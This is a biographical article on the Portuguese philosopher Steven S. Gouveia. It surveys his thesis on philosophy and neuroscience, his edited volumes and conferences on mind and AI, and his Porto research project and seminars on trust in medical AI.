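# Steven S. Gouveia: Career and Work in the Philosophy of Mind, Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence

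## Education and doctoral work at the University of Minho, 2012 to 2022

Steven S. Gouveia, born in 1992, is a Portuguese philosopher of mind who now works mostly on the ethics of artificial intelligence in medicine. He has held a research contract at the University of Porto since May 2023, for a project that lasts six years according to his speaker biography at TEDxNOVA, a Lisbon talks event. He came to this topic after asking what, if anything, philosophers and neuroscientists can contribute to each other's study of the mind.

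### Studies in Braga

Gouveia studied for his first degree, in philosophy, at the University of Minho in Braga from 2012 to 2015. His CV on Ciência Vitae, the Portuguese register of researchers, lists a final mark of 17.33 out of 20. In his last year, from September 2014, he was president of the philosophy students' association and was already editing the student journal *Apeiron*.

Gouveia began his doctorate at Minho in November 2015 and finished it on 22 June 2021. He presented the project at the university in his first month, under a title almost identical to that of the finished thesis. FCT, Portugal's public research funder, supported him from September 2017 to April 2021. The university's record of the thesis confirms the funder and the grade, *Muito bom* ("very good"), which his CV describes as the highest possible.

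His two supervisors were Manuel Curado, a philosopher at Minho who also edited books with him, and Georg Northoff, a German philosopher and neuroscientist at the University of Ottawa. Gouveia's CV lists him as a visiting researcher in the Mind, Brain Imaging and Neuroethics unit there from 2016 to 2020. A biography at IFILNOVA, the philosophy institute of NOVA University Lisbon, also mentions the visits but gives no dates. Neither page shows how long he spent in Canada. His collaboration with Northoff is better documented by a 2019 chapter on perception, published under both names. Gouveia drafted it and Northoff supervised the science.

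### The problem of the thesis

In *Abordagens Neurofilosóficas Redutivas e Não-Redutivas à Informação e aos Qualia*, Gouveia (2021) asks how philosophers and neuroscientists could work together on the conscious mind, and whether they should try, given how different their methods are. Philosophers have traditionally worked a priori, which means that they justify their claims by reasoning alone. For example, we can know that all bachelors are unmarried without surveying them. Neuroscientists work a posteriori, which means that they have to take measurements to justify their claims.

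Neurophilosophers use findings from neuroscience to address philosophical questions about the mind, and philosophical analysis to examine neuroscience. Gouveia suspects that most of them, and most of their opponents, start from unexamined assumptions about what philosophy is, and confuse what philosophers do with what they ought to do. In his thesis, he tries to expose those assumptions by setting out four positions on how the two disciplines relate and examining how each affects the concepts of information and qualia.

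Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how pain feels. Gouveia separates four uses of the word. The weakest covers whatever character an experience has when one attends to it. In the strongest sense, qualia cannot be described, and no one can be wrong about their own.

Much of the argument about them goes back to a 1982 thought experiment by the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a brilliant neuroscientist, knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Then she leaves the room and sees a red flower. If she learns something new, the physical facts left out some truth about seeing red, and physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false. Gouveia identifies the claim that she learns something new as one of the most disputed steps in the argument.

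### Four ways to explain a pain

A reductive approach to the mind holds that neuroscience can eventually answer our questions about the mind entirely in neuroscientific terms. A non-reductive approach denies this. Not all of Gouveia's four positions fit clearly into either approach, and the example of a stubbed toe shows how they differ.

Gouveia uses the term "isolationists" for people who want to keep philosophy and neuroscience apart. His examples are the philosopher Peter Hacker and the neuroscientist Max Bennett, who wrote *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003) together. On their view, a neuroscientist can find out what has to happen in the nerves for a person to be in pain, and a philosopher can explain how the word "pain" works: we learn it from public signs, such as a yelp and a clutched foot, and we often know that somebody else is in pain. After that, they think, no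 private feel remains to be explained, because talk of one is a confusion about words.

Reductionists such as Patricia Churchland and John Bickle expect much more from the study of the brain. For them, reduction is first of all a relation between theories. Physicists could say that light is electromagnetic radiation only after they had reduced the theory of light to the theory of electromagnetism. In the toe example, one classic method, from the philosophers of science Ernest Nagel and Carl Hempel, would start with a supposed law of neuroscience that brain state B1 causes brain state B2. It would then add two "bridge laws": whoever is in B1 is in pain, and whoever is in B2 wants relief. The everyday law that pain makes people want relief then looks like a consequence of brain science.

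Strictly, it follows only for pains that come with B1. An animal with a very different nervous system might feel pain without B1. Gouveia discusses this objection, which is known as multiple realisation. Some philosophers therefore accept only the identity claim that pain is B1. Churchland goes further and expects scientists to eventually discard most of our ordinary mental concepts.

The third position, neurophenomenology, comes from Francisco Varela. He wanted careful first-person descriptions of experience alongside the recordings, and he counted the body and its surroundings as part of what scientists must explain. In the toe example, scientists would ask the sufferer how the pain unfolds and match the answer to the measurements. Gouveia and Leite (2026), in a later article in *Philosophy and Neuroscience*, illustrate this with the philosopher Alva Noë's example that nobody finds the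 value of a five-euro note by putting it under a microscope.

Gouveia defends the fourth, Northoff's non-reductive neurophilosophy. It keeps felt experience in the account throughout and gives neither philosophy nor neuroscience final authority. In the article's example, researchers start from the philosophical concept of conscious seeing and turn it into a hypothesis, such as that conscious seeing depends on certain patterns of activity in the prefrontal cortex. They scan people who notice a picture and people who don't because a visual mask hides it. Then they use the result to revise the concept if necessary, and repeat the process. For pain, they would start with felt pain, look for what distinguishes it from an injury that nobody feels, and revise their concept of pain in light of the findings.

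### The book of 2022

The year after his doctorate, Gouveia (2022) published the thesis's argument in English as *Philosophy and Neuroscience: A Methodological Analysis*, with Palgrave Macmillan. The book's six chapters have nearly the same titles as the first six of the thesis, which make up its comparative core. They cover the problem, the four positions in turn, and then qualia and information. The book leaves out the thesis's two chapters of applications, on perception and predictive processing, both of which he had already published in English elsewhere.

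He objects to the reductionists that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires may not be a theory at all, in which case neuroscience has nothing to reduce. He criticizes Varela's followers for leaning on introspection and notes that they disagree about whether their method is more than a source of hints for experimenters. The thesis also criticizes his own side, suggesting that non-reductive neurophilosophers may mix up levels of description and that a discipline between philosophy and neuroscience may change neither. He cautiously concludes that the fourth position keeps the strengths of the other three and avoids their worst faults.

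How far that conclusion holds depends on Gouveia's standard for judging the positions, which is whether they define concepts in a way that is both empirically and conceptually plausible. This standard is very close to Northoff's method, and an isolationist would reject it, since on the isolationist view no finding can make a concept more or less plausible. The comparison is therefore useful to readers who already think that facts and concepts should correct each other, but it gives those who doubt this less of an argument than they might expect from the four-way layout. The test is also weaker for information than for qualia. Gouveia admits that the four schools don't explicitly define information, so he has to work from what they imply about "information processing".

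Palgrave's page for Gouveia's book carries five endorsements. One is by Northoff, his supervisor, and at least three of the other four endorsers (Paul Thagard, Nicholas Georgalis and Joseph LeDoux) had already taken part in conferences, courses or films that Gouveia organised or presented. The endorsements agree on what the book defends. Daniel Hutto, the fifth endorser, writes that Gouveia finds the first three approaches inadequate and supports the non-reductionist one.

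### Against Bennett and Hacker

Gouveia has argued against isolationism longer than against any other position. In April 2016, five months into his doctorate, he gave a seminar talk titled "Why Bennett and Hacker are wrong about philosophy and neuroscience" (in Portuguese) to the Mind, Language and Action Group (MLAG), a philosophy research group in Porto. He made the case at length in the second chapter of his thesis.

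Bennett and Hacker argue that a statement has to make sense before anyone can ask whether it is true, and that deciding whether it makes sense is a job for philosophers. They apply this to the way neuroscientists write about the brain. Francis Crick wrote that the brain believes things and makes interpretations, and António Damásio wrote that brains decide. Bennett and Hacker call this the mereological fallacy (mereology is the study of parts and wholes), because words like "believe" and "decide" apply to a whole person, and a brain is only a part of one. A brain cannot behave like someone who has decided. They draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we can say only of a living human being, and of what behaves like one, that it sees or is conscious. Because the mistake is not about facts, no experiment could correct it.

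Gouveia first answers that the meanings of words change. People once used "fly" for birds, but now that there are aircraft, nobody thinks a passenger who flies to another continent has misused the word. "The brain decides" might be a similar extension, and perhaps even a discovery.

For the rest of his argument he relies on Daniel Dennett and John Searle, whom Bennett and Hacker attack in the appendices to their book. Dennett objects that Bennett and Hacker keep appealing to rules for using words without stating any, and so assume what they need to prove. He also thinks that finding out how people use words is empirical work. In his view, when Crick writes that the brain believes something, Crick is attributing a weaker form of belief to part of a person, which helps to explain how the whole person can have beliefs in the full sense.

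Searle objects instead that even if a brain cannot be the *subject* that thinks, thinking could still happen *in* the brain. He argues that Bennett and Hacker give no separate argument that it doesn't. In his view, they also confuse pain with the behaviour that entitles us to say someone is in pain.

Searle's reply is better because it accepts everything Wittgenstein said and still blocks the conclusion. Dennett's demand for the rules is weaker than it looks, since people often spot misuses without being able to state the rule. In a 1990 book that Gouveia quotes, Hacker had also allowed scientists to introduce new uses of words, as long as they explain them and say when they apply. The dispute therefore depends on whether neuroscientists have done that for "believe" and "decide", or whether they switch between the new sense and the old one. That has to be settled case by case, and Gouveia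 mostly argues in general terms.

The philosopher Joshua Knobe compared highly cited papers in the philosophy of mind and found that about five-eighths of those from 1960 to 1999 used purely a priori methods, compared with about one-eighth of those from 2009 to 2013. Gouveia reports this shift but declines to use it as an argument, because how most philosophers work does not establish how they should work. Later in the thesis, he applies the isolationists' warning to his own writing, asking readers not to take him literally when he writes that the brain selects information from the world.

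The specialists Gouveia and Leite surveyed are less hostile to Bennett and Hacker than Gouveia is. Of the 230 respondents, about two-thirds of them philosophers, 53.0% considered the mereological fallacy a fair charge and 21.7% rejected it. Yet only 3.0% chose isolationism, while 70.9% chose the non-reductive option. The wording may have raised support for that option, because it offered collaboration "in equal measure" while the reductive one offered the replacement of philosophy. Still, many respondents evidently think that neuroscientists talk loosely about brains and that philosophers should work with them anyway. In arguing against isolationism, Gouveia treats the two questions as more closely linked than these respondents do.

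### The prediction fallacy

The last chapter of the thesis puts the non-reductive method to work on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself by the errors. On this theory perception is a kind of inference. The brain holds a hypothesis H about what is out there, receives evidence E, and updates roughly as Bayes' theorem prescribes:

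P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

The new confidence in H depends on how well H predicted the evidence and how likely H seemed beforehand. Some supporters hope to explain nearly everything about the mind this way, including consciousness.

Gouveia splits that hope into two questions: why one content is selected rather than another, and why a selected content is conscious at all. He thinks the theory does well on the first. His evidence is a 2008 brain-imaging study of Rubin's vase, a drawing that people see sometimes as a vase and sometimes as two faces. Andreas Kleinschmidt's group found that activity in a face-sensitive brain area before the picture appeared affected which of the two people saw. The drawing stayed the same, so earlier brain activity helped determine the content.

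The prediction fallacy is to treat an answer to the first question as an answer to the second. Most of what the brain processes never reaches awareness. A driver on a familiar road takes in the houses without noticing them, until an accident blocks the way and she sees that some are quite attractive. Her predictions had guided her perfectly well until then. Gouveia also cites experiments in which people's accuracy about signals from inside their own bodies, such as heartbeats, did not match their awareness of them.

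He presented versions of this argument at meetings in Portugal and Switzerland in 2018 and 2019, and published it in English in 2020. It draws heavily on Northoff, whose 2018 book he cites for both the fallacy and its solution. The objection works against anyone who holds that a content is conscious simply because the brain has selected it. Gouveia himself calls that strong reading absurd, and hardly anyone would deny his weaker version, that some selected contents may be conscious. A more careful defender of predictive processing could say that only certain predictions become conscious, and try to find what distinguishes them.

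Gouveia's own answer is that the missing ingredient lies in how brain activity is organised in time and space, and in how it meshes with the body and the world. He takes four mechanisms from Northoff:

- *Nestedness*: slow and fast rhythms of spontaneous activity sit inside one another, and this fixes the level of consciousness, for instance whether someone is conscious at all.
- *Alignment*: ongoing activity falls into step with what arrives from outside, which selects the content and gives it form.
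- *Expansion*: the early response to a stimulus spreads, and this accounts for the felt side of experience.
- *Globalisation*: the later response makes the content available for thought and report.

Prediction remains part of this larger scheme. Usefully, the scheme ties each of its parts to a type of experiment. The first is studied through recordings at rest, the second through activity before a stimulus, and the third and fourth through activity after it, without and with a report from the subject. But the account of feeling depends entirely on the third part, and Gouveia's question about predictive processing applies to it unchanged. Even if the early response does spread whenever people feel something, why should spreading feel like anything? On this point, the thesis offers correlations and a promise of further work.

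## Edited books, conferences and recorded conversations, 2013 to 2026

Gouveia began editing in 2013, a year after starting his degree, when he brought out the first issue of *Apeiron*, the philosophy students' journal at Minho. His CV on Ciência Vitae lists ten more issues by the end of 2016. The first issue was general, but he gave each later one a theme: philosophy of mind, medieval philosophy, poetry, politics and law, cinema, computation and artificial intelligence, animal rights, religion, war and democracy, and finally neuroscience and psychology. The AI issue, number 7, came out in 2015, eight years before he took up his research contract on AI in medicine. He also wrote for the journal on consciousness, the medieval philosopher Averroes and the nature of war.

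### Conferences in Braga and Porto

Several of those themes were also conference topics. In 2015 Gouveia helped organise a symposium on the philosophy of mind at Minho with William Child of Oxford, Tillmann Vierkant of Edinburgh and Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who works on consciousness and the self. Gouveia's own talk was on the seven deadly sins of the philosophy of mind. Minho hosted international conferences on the same subject in 2016, with David Papineau and Tim Crane, and in 2017, with Andy Clark, one of the main philosophical advocates of predictive processing.

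A fourth took place in March 2023 at the Catholic University in Braga. It covered the "4E" approach, which holds that thinking is embodied, embedded, enacted and extended, and so depends on more than the brain. The speakers included Shaun Gallagher, a leading philosopher of embodied thinking, and Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed much of the mathematics of predictive processing.

From 2017 to 2020 Gouveia was also vice-president of Episteme & Logos, a non-profit association that tries to make academic knowledge accessible to the public. In 2017 he organised six events with it, on democracy, bioethics, film, philosophy for children, the mind, and AI and information. Luciano Floridi, then an Oxford philosopher of information, spoke at the AI and information event in Porto that December. In June 2019 the Australian ethicist Peter Singer was a keynote speaker at the association's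 three-day ethics conference in Porto. On his CV, Gouveia describes himself as the "main organizer" of all these meetings but lists his formal role in most of them as co-organiser, so others evidently shared the work.

Several speakers at Gouveia's conferences later wrote for his books. Four of the six speakers he names for the 2015 symposium wrote for his first joint volume on the mind two years later. Singer wrote the preface to Gouveia's own book on ethics, *Homo Ignarus* (2020), and Viriato Soromenho-Marques wrote the afterword. Both had spoken at the 2019 conference.

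### The volumes with Manuel Curado

Manuel Curado, who was also one of Gouveia's doctoral supervisors, is a professor of philosophy at Minho, where he teaches the philosophy of mind and the history of philosophy in Portugal. He has written books on consciousness, biomedical law, machine translation, and God and science. He also prepared the first critical edition of an eighteenth-century manuscript by Isaac Samuda, a Portuguese Jewish physician and fellow of the Royal Society.

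Their first book together was *Philosophy of Mind: Contemporary Perspectives* (Cambridge Scholars Publishing, 2017). It starts from the question of why we have feelings and conscious experience at all. Its five parts cover the self, sensory experience (including smell and colour), AI, the relation between neuroscience and philosophy, and the history of the field. Gouveia wrote the introduction with Curado. He and the philosopher Diana Neiva also wrote a chapter on mind uploading, the idea of transferring a person's mind to a computer.

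Curado and Gouveia (2019), in *Automata's Inner Movie*, ask whether artificial beings could ever have an "inner movie" like ours, and what we would owe them if they did. The "movie" is conscious experience, such as enjoying a glass of Portuguese red wine. The book's eighteen chapters, in five parts, run from the history of the mind-body problem, through science, perception and memory, to AI and the ethics of big data. Few of them address the title question directly. Liat Lavi's chapter comes close, comparing the treatment of robots with debates about animal rights. She suggests that both debates rest on a physicalist and functionalist picture of human beings, and that ethics would do better without it.

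Northoff's preface divides neurophilosophy into three kinds of work. Empirical neurophilosophers look for the brain processes behind free will or the self, theoretical ones work out how to link concepts to findings, and practical ones deal with ethics. Gouveia's thesis is mostly theoretical in this sense. His opening chapter introduces the philosophy of mind and argues that reductionism is scientifically and logically implausible. In the introduction, he and Curado define reductionism as the view that *all* philosophical concepts should be reduced to empirical ones. This view is easier to refute than the positions he examines in his thesis, since a reductionist about pain need not be one about justice, for example.

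Curado's own chapter is a polemic arguing that the philosophy of mind should not exist. He argues that the field has had plenty of time, that it consists of one part of the mind trying to understand the others, and that the people who practise it today ignore thousands of earlier attempts. This is an odd chapter to include alongside one that introduces students to the subject, and the editors do not try to reconcile the two.

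Gouveia edited *Perception, Cognition and Aesthetics* (Routledge, 2019) with two others, one of whom, Dena Shottenkirk, had spoken at the 2016 conference. The collection combines questions about perception and thought with questions about art. Gouveia wrote the introduction with both co-editors. His other contribution was a chapter on perception, written with Northoff, which he had tried out at a Lisbon seminar in August 2017.

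### Predictive Minds

In *Predictive Minds* (2023), their latest joint volume, Curado and Gouveia ask whether predictive processing could become a theory of everything about the mind or will only ever explain particular mental phenomena. They compare the brain in its skull to a person shut in a room who receives only signals from outside. That person knows that a recording of rain is not rain, but what the equally isolated brain produces from its signals seems completely real to us.

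Curado and Gouveia show how prediction works with a picture of black blotches that means nothing to most people. A second version adds a line that traces a cow's head. Readers who return to the first version can't help seeing the cow, although nothing on that page has changed. On the predictive account, the line allowed the brain to update its model, which now organises the old input. A friend's verbal hint or a finger moving over the page might have the same effect. Curado and Gouveia add that the raw pattern contains more information than the stable image, and that people lose some of it when they settle on a cow.

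The example is good, but the reader was conscious of the blotches before she saw the cow, so the update explains only the change in what she sees. The prediction fallacy from Gouveia's thesis would apply here, but he and Curado don't mention it in the introduction, and he wrote nothing else in the book.

Metzinger and Wanja Wiese open the volume with a guide to the key concepts. The next chapters, on metaphysics and the emotions, contain some disagreement. José Araya, for example, rejects the view of some predictive-processing theorists that emotions are a kind of perception, and argues that they are ways of regulating the body. Three chapters then apply the theory to delusions, illusions about one's own body, and gambling. The gambling chapter argues that a gambler's behaviour could count as rational when seen in terms of prediction. Matthew Sims looks at the limits of the theory as an account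 of direct perception, and the last chapter offers a mathematical method for studying information in the brain.

Sofiia Rappe reviewed the book for *Philosophical Psychology* in *The ever-expanding predictive mind* (2024). She cites work by Matteo Colombo and Stephan Hartmann on unification and explanation in Bayesian cognitive science, which is directly relevant to the editors' question about a theory of everything. Rappe is at Ruhr University Bochum, as are Wiese and Sims. Thomas Parr, a neuroscientist at University College London, endorsed the paperback and praised its accessible introduction to the theory (Vernon Press, 2024).

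### The Age of Artificial Intelligence

Gouveia was the sole editor of his main collection on AI, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He begins it with the chess match of May 1997 in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In the deciding game, Kasparov made a pawn move that allowed Deep Blue to sacrifice a knight. He would not have risked the move against a human, but he believed computers did not make such sacrifices. Deep Blue did, and Kasparov resigned on move 19.

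For Gouveia, the match also settled an older question about how to build a chess program. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had distinguished programs that calculate enormous numbers of positions by brute force from programs that play strategically, more as people do. Shannon expected the strategic approach to win, but Deep Blue used brute force, examining about 200 million positions a second.

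Gouveia concludes that machines can outdo us at any task we can describe and codify. He also concludes that "strong AI", which he defines as a conscious machine, may never come, because we don't understand consciousness. He was writing in September 2019, when most AI systems still did one narrow task each, but by his definition even a machine that matched people at every task would not be strong AI unless it was conscious.

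The book has twenty chapters in five sections: intelligence; consciousness and simulation; art and language; the ethics of brain implants and enhancement; and the ethics of AI. Gouveia's own chapter is on whether we live in a computer simulation. The contributors disagree widely:

- Daniel Dennett argues that human-like AI is possible in theory, but that nobody may ever build it, because it would cost too much and teach us too little.
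- Cody Turner argues that there is a feeling of thinking that does not depend on the senses, so a conscious AI might not need a body.
- Nicole Hall, in the very next chapter, argues that aesthetic experience, for instance of a landscape, is fundamental to human consciousness and separates it from AI.
- David Pearce, a transhumanist who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, considers whether people will merge with intelligent machines, lose their place to them or evolve alongside them. He finds only the last plausible.
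- Hasse Hämäläinen argues that machines with the same capacities as people should have the same rights and obligations.
- Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy describe how someone might build a malevolent AI, in order to push safety researchers to find the weak points first.

Some of this material was not new in 2020. Dennett's chapter shares its title with the last chapter of his 2017 book, and the chapter by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge shares its title with his well-known 1993 essay on the technological singularity. The book works better as a sampler of positions than as a debate, because Gouveia summarises each chapter in turn without contrasting them. Turner and Hall, for example, take opposing views on what a machine would need to have a mind like ours, but readers have to notice this for themselves.

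### Academic presses and self-publishing

Gouveia had edited eleven published books by the end of 2023. Seven came from academic publishers: the four with Curado described above; *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*; *Philosophy and Film* (Routledge, 2019), edited with Neiva and Chris Rawls; and *The Philosophy and Science of Predictive Processing* (Bloomsbury, 2020), which has chapters by Friston and others. The bookseller BookCurl lists Curado and the Lisbon philosopher Dina Mendonça as his co-editors on the Bloomsbury book.

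The other four came out through Amazon or CreateSpace, its former self-publishing service, neither of which required a press to review the manuscript. Three are in Portuguese, on the arts (2016), democracy (2017, with a preface by Noam Chomsky) and bioethics (2018, with a preface by Singer). Gouveia wrote a chapter for each of these three. In the democracy book he argues against democracy as ignorant and unjust, and in the bioethics book he discusses the difference between killing and letting die. The fourth, from 2022, is a book of conversations about AI.

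A 2023 flyer from Vernon Press credits Gouveia with thirteen academic books "with Routledge, Palgrave, or Bloomsbury". His CV shows four with those three presses, and his total reaches thirteen only if it includes some self-published volumes.

### The documentary and the conversations

In December 2020 Gouveia released a free documentary on YouTube, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, in which he interviews Singer and twelve other researchers. None of the thirteen wrote for the book of the same name. They include Paul Thagard, a Canadian philosopher and cognitive scientist; Sabina Leonelli, who studies the use of data in science; Joshua Jowitt, a lawyer interested in whether animals and AI systems could be legal persons; and David Harris Smith, whose projects include a hitchhiking robot called hitchBOT.

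Gouveia's GoFundMe appeal, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, lists planned topics including autonomous weapons, sex robots, machine consciousness, technological unemployment and universal basic income. Donors who gave €75 would get a copy of the book. The appeal names Miguel Barbosa as producer and director, while Gouveia's CV lists Miguel Oliveira as director and Oliveira Produções as producer.

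He continued in 2021 with a video series, "Conversations on Artificial Intelligence". Its first two guests, Thagard and the German ethicist Wulf Loh, had both been in the film. The 2022 book of conversations probably grew out of the same interviews, since the six contributors named in his CV (Singer, Loh, Fabio Fossa, Shawn Kaplan, Radu Uszkai and Jowitt) had all been in the film too. The book appears in his CV under two titles, *Artificial Intelligence: Conversations about the New World* and *Thinking the New World: Conversations on Artificial Intelligence*.

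### Online courses

Since August 2021 Gouveia has also run short online courses in which well-known guests join him for a session. The early courses usually had three or four 90-minute seminars.

| Date | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Ethics and poverty | Peter Singer |
| September 2021 | Artificial intelligence | Natasha Vita-More |
| November 2021 | Democracy | Noam Chomsky |
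| December 2021 | Minds, brains and robots | Georg Northoff |
| January–February 2022 | The brain | Joseph LeDoux, Anil Seth |
| April 2022 | Ethics | Paul Bloom, Jeff McMahan |
| May 2022 | Cinema and philosophy | Slavoj Žižek |
| June 2022 | Consciousness | Roger Penrose, David Chalmers, Christof Koch |
| April 2023 | The conscious mind | Nicholas Humphrey, Susan Blackmore, Karl Friston |
| August 2023 | Mind, brain and machine | Miguel Nicolelis, Rebecca Goldstein |
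| August 2026 | The ethics of AI | Daron Acemoglu, Brian Greene, Roman Yampolskiy, Fernando Ribeiro |

Gouveia's CV still lists the Žižek course as forthcoming, so it is not evidence that the course took place. It gives student numbers only for the two 2023 courses (60 and 50). He posted excerpts on YouTube from his debates with Singer on effective altruism and with Chomsky on democracy.

The courses probably also provided material for *The Odyssey of the Mind*, a book of dialogues on the brain and consciousness. Gouveia's CV lists it as submitted, with Amazon as publisher and 2024 as the date. In a message titled *TEDx Talk on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, sent to a neuroscience mailing list, he announces the Portuguese version, *Odisseia da Mente*, as a new book with Penrose, Chalmers and Seth, who had all been guests in 2022.

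The 2026 course was more ambitious. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an announcement by A.S.CENT, the University of Palermo's centre for advanced studies, lists four two-hour evenings on Zoom from 25 to 28 August. Gouveia had been a visiting fellow at the centre. Each evening was to combine a lecture with a live debate, and participants needed no technical or philosophical training. Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, was to discuss democracy and work, and the physicist Greene was to discuss science and education. The other two guests were Yampolskiy, who had co-written two chapters of the 2020 collection, and Ribeiro, the singer of the Portuguese metal band Moonspell, who had taken part in Gouveia's symposium on philosophy and the arts at Minho ten years earlier. Yampolskiy was to discuss medicine, bias and existential risk, and Ribeiro was to discuss the arts.

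## Research posts and the Porto project on medical AI, 2016 to 2026

During his doctorate, Gouveia collaborated with two philosophy groups, one in Porto and one in Lisbon. He started his first research job four months after finishing the doctorate and has now held three. The dates below come from his CV on Ciência Vitae.

| Dates | Role | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | Collaborator | Mind, Language and Action Group (MLAG), University of Porto |
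| 2018–2020 | Collaborator | Lisbon Mind and Reasoning Group, NOVA University Lisbon |
| November 2021–May 2022 | Postdoctoral researcher | The Royal's Institute of Mental Health Research, Ottawa |
| September 2022–March 2023 | Postdoctoral researcher | Catholic University of Portugal, Braga |
| Since 1 May 2023 | Contracted researcher | Faculty of Arts, University of Porto |

Gouveia's biographies differ slightly from his CV. The one for his talk *Putting Health First*, scheduled for September 2025, describes him only as a former visiting researcher in Ottawa, which fits his doctoral visits but omits the postdoc. It lists his Braga post as "Researcher Fellow" of the university's Centre for Philosophical and Humanistic Studies, probably the same job under another title. The CV is the better source because it gives exact start and end dates, although both accounts probably come from Gouveia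 himself.

He presented his argument about the prediction fallacy to the Lisbon group in February 2019 and his comparison of philosophy and neuroscience in September 2021. The group has since changed its name, apparently to the Lisbon Mind, Cognition and Knowledge Group, which IFILNOVA lists as part of its ArgLab.

Gouveia turned to medical AI before he got the Porto contract. He spoke about AI at a Porto health school in 2018 and 2019, but his first talk with medical AI in the title was in July 2022, between the two postdocs. From September to December that year, he gave another talk, on the "epistemic gap" in medical algorithms, in Porto, Rio de Janeiro and Santiago de Compostela.

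### The Mind, Language and Action Group

MLAG is a research group at Porto's Institute of Philosophy. Its members work mostly in the analytic tradition, which emphasizes explicit argument and the close study of language. According to MLAG, Sofia Miguens founded the group in 2005, building on work at an older Porto unit for modern and contemporary philosophy. Miguens is a full professor at Porto and directed the institute from 2019 to 2022. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists her as the group's principal investigator, and she was still leading the group in July 2025, according to her Gulbenkian foundation profile.

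Miguens and Gouveia had met professionally by 2015, when she took part in his symposium on the philosophy of mind at Minho. The following year, he criticized Bennett and Hacker at MLAG, though the group's agenda for 2015 to 2020 had Wittgenstein, on whom they rely, as a guiding reference. But Miguens had also written a book on Dennett, one of the two philosophers Gouveia used against them.

That agenda covered self-knowledge, hallucination, and contextualism, the view that what a speaker says with a sentence depends on the occasion. According to the Avant conference site, the group applied contextualism to representation and agency from 2018 to 2022. Neither plan included medicine, so Gouveia's project seems to have brought the group a new subject.

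### The FCT contract

FCT supports Gouveia's post through contract 2022.02527.CEECIND. "CEECIND" refers to the individual competition in FCT's scientific employment scheme, which funds individual researchers, unlike ordinary project grants, which fund teams. Researchers with doctorates apply with their own plans, and FCT pays for their employment at a Portuguese institution for up to six years.

This helps explain why biographies such as the one at CFCUL, the University of Lisbon's centre for the philosophy of science, describe him as leading a research project at MLAG. His CV gives no end date, but six years from his start would be the end of April 2029.

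The project's title is "(Rebuilding) Trust in (black-box) algorithmic decision making: the Case of Medicine". A black-box system might classify a scan as showing cancer without giving the doctor any way to trace how it reached that result. Gouveia thinks this opens a "trust gap" between patients and doctors.

He has also worked on other topics. Between May and early December 2023 he gave talks or appeared on panels 24 times. Eight of these events had medicine or health in the title, and others were on free will, consciousness and sex robots.

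### The rTAIM seminars

The project's regular activity is a series of online seminars called Rebuilding Trust in AI Medicine, or rTAIM. Gouveia gave the first on 17 May 2023, a week after presenting the project to bioethicists at Ghent University. Anyone can offer to present research on the theme. The organisers call the seminars monthly, though they break for the summer, and the 28th is due 36 months after the first.

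The speakers include philosophers, doctors and engineers. The eleventh was Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a moral philosopher at Duke University. Gouveia (2024) announced the twelfth, Francesco Prinzi of the University of Palermo, in *12th rTAIM Online Seminar*. Prinzi's topic was the practical obstacles to using AI decision-support tools in health care.

In September 2025 Nadia Primc, a medical ethicist at Heidelberg, took up the project's central word, "trustworthy". An expert group set up by the EU had introduced the term "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and some philosophers objected that trust only makes sense between people. In the abstract for Instituto de Filosofia's *rTAIM Seminar #21* (2025), Primc accepts that AI systems lack what makes a person trustworthy. But she thinks health services can't use these systems successfully without something like trust, so we should carefully extend the word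 to cover them. This is a good reason to keep talking about trust, but it doesn't show whether a particular system deserves it, which is what a patient would want to know.

Later talks moved further from the black box. Markus Rüther, an ethicist at the Jülich research centre, spoke in October on "meaningfulness gaps" in medical AI, according to Instituto de Filosofia's *rTAIM Seminar #22* (2025). Instituto de Filosofia's *rTAIM Seminar #27*, in April 2026, was about AI health monitoring as a gendered practice.

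For the 28th, on 27 May 2026, the neuroscientist Hanna Poikonen and the sociologist Tuukka Toivonen chose wearable devices such as smart rings. A ring might report that its owner slept badly when she feels fine. In *Embodied sovereignty and the phenomenology of enhancing our health and intelligence*, they argue for a right to put one's own experience of the body first, and for actively training that awareness. They point out that the brain uses different networks for attention to the outside world and attention to oneself, and say that the two cannot be active at once. They infer that people who rely only on device data may lose touch with how they feel. That is possible, but the brain finding gives it little support, because people switch between the two kinds of attention all day. A reading might even prompt someone to notice that she is tired.

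### Conferences and workshops

Gouveia also organises a conference series on the ethics of AI. He chaired the second conference at Porto on 28–30 November 2023, with Heidi Mertes of Ghent, Simona Tiribelli of Macerata and Inês Dutra of Porto as keynote speakers. His CV lists no first conference under that name, and the closest match is the 2017 Porto meeting on AI and information. The third conference took place in 2024, when Jordan Wadden, a clinical ethicist in Toronto, won its Ethics of AI Award. The Instituto de Filosofia mentions the award in its biography of Wadden, who later gave an rTAIM seminar.

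The book of abstracts for the University of Porto's *4th International Conference on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows how wide the series has become. Gouveia chaired the organising committee, on which Miguens also sat, and the book lists his FCT contract first among the conference's sources of support. The conference ran online on 24–25 July and in Porto on 28–30 July. Three of the eight keynote talks were mainly about health care:

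- Raquel Almeida, from a health school in Porto, spoke on AI in mental health, where a system may miss the psychological complexity of a disorder.
- Jesmin Jahan Tithi, an AI scientist at Intel, presented Z-Inspection, a procedure in which people from several disciplines work through how a system would be used, and look for ethical conflicts from its design to its deployment.
- Gabriel Ferreira, a Brazilian philosopher, applied inferentialism to medical reasoning. On this theory, to understand "the patient has pneumonia" is to know what would justify saying it and what else it commits a doctor to. Ferreira suggested that it could help both doctors and designers of explainable AI to spell out their reasons.

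The other keynote speakers spoke on topics such as friendship with chatbots, romantic AI, and how well language models advise people on risky decisions. In a parallel session, Alexandre Erler asked when it is wrong to make a digital clone of someone, such as a dead relative. He proposed that it is at least somewhat wrong if the clone acts as the person's spokesperson and says things the person would have objected to. Siobhain Lash won the 2025 award for a talk on employers and the trade in workers' health data.

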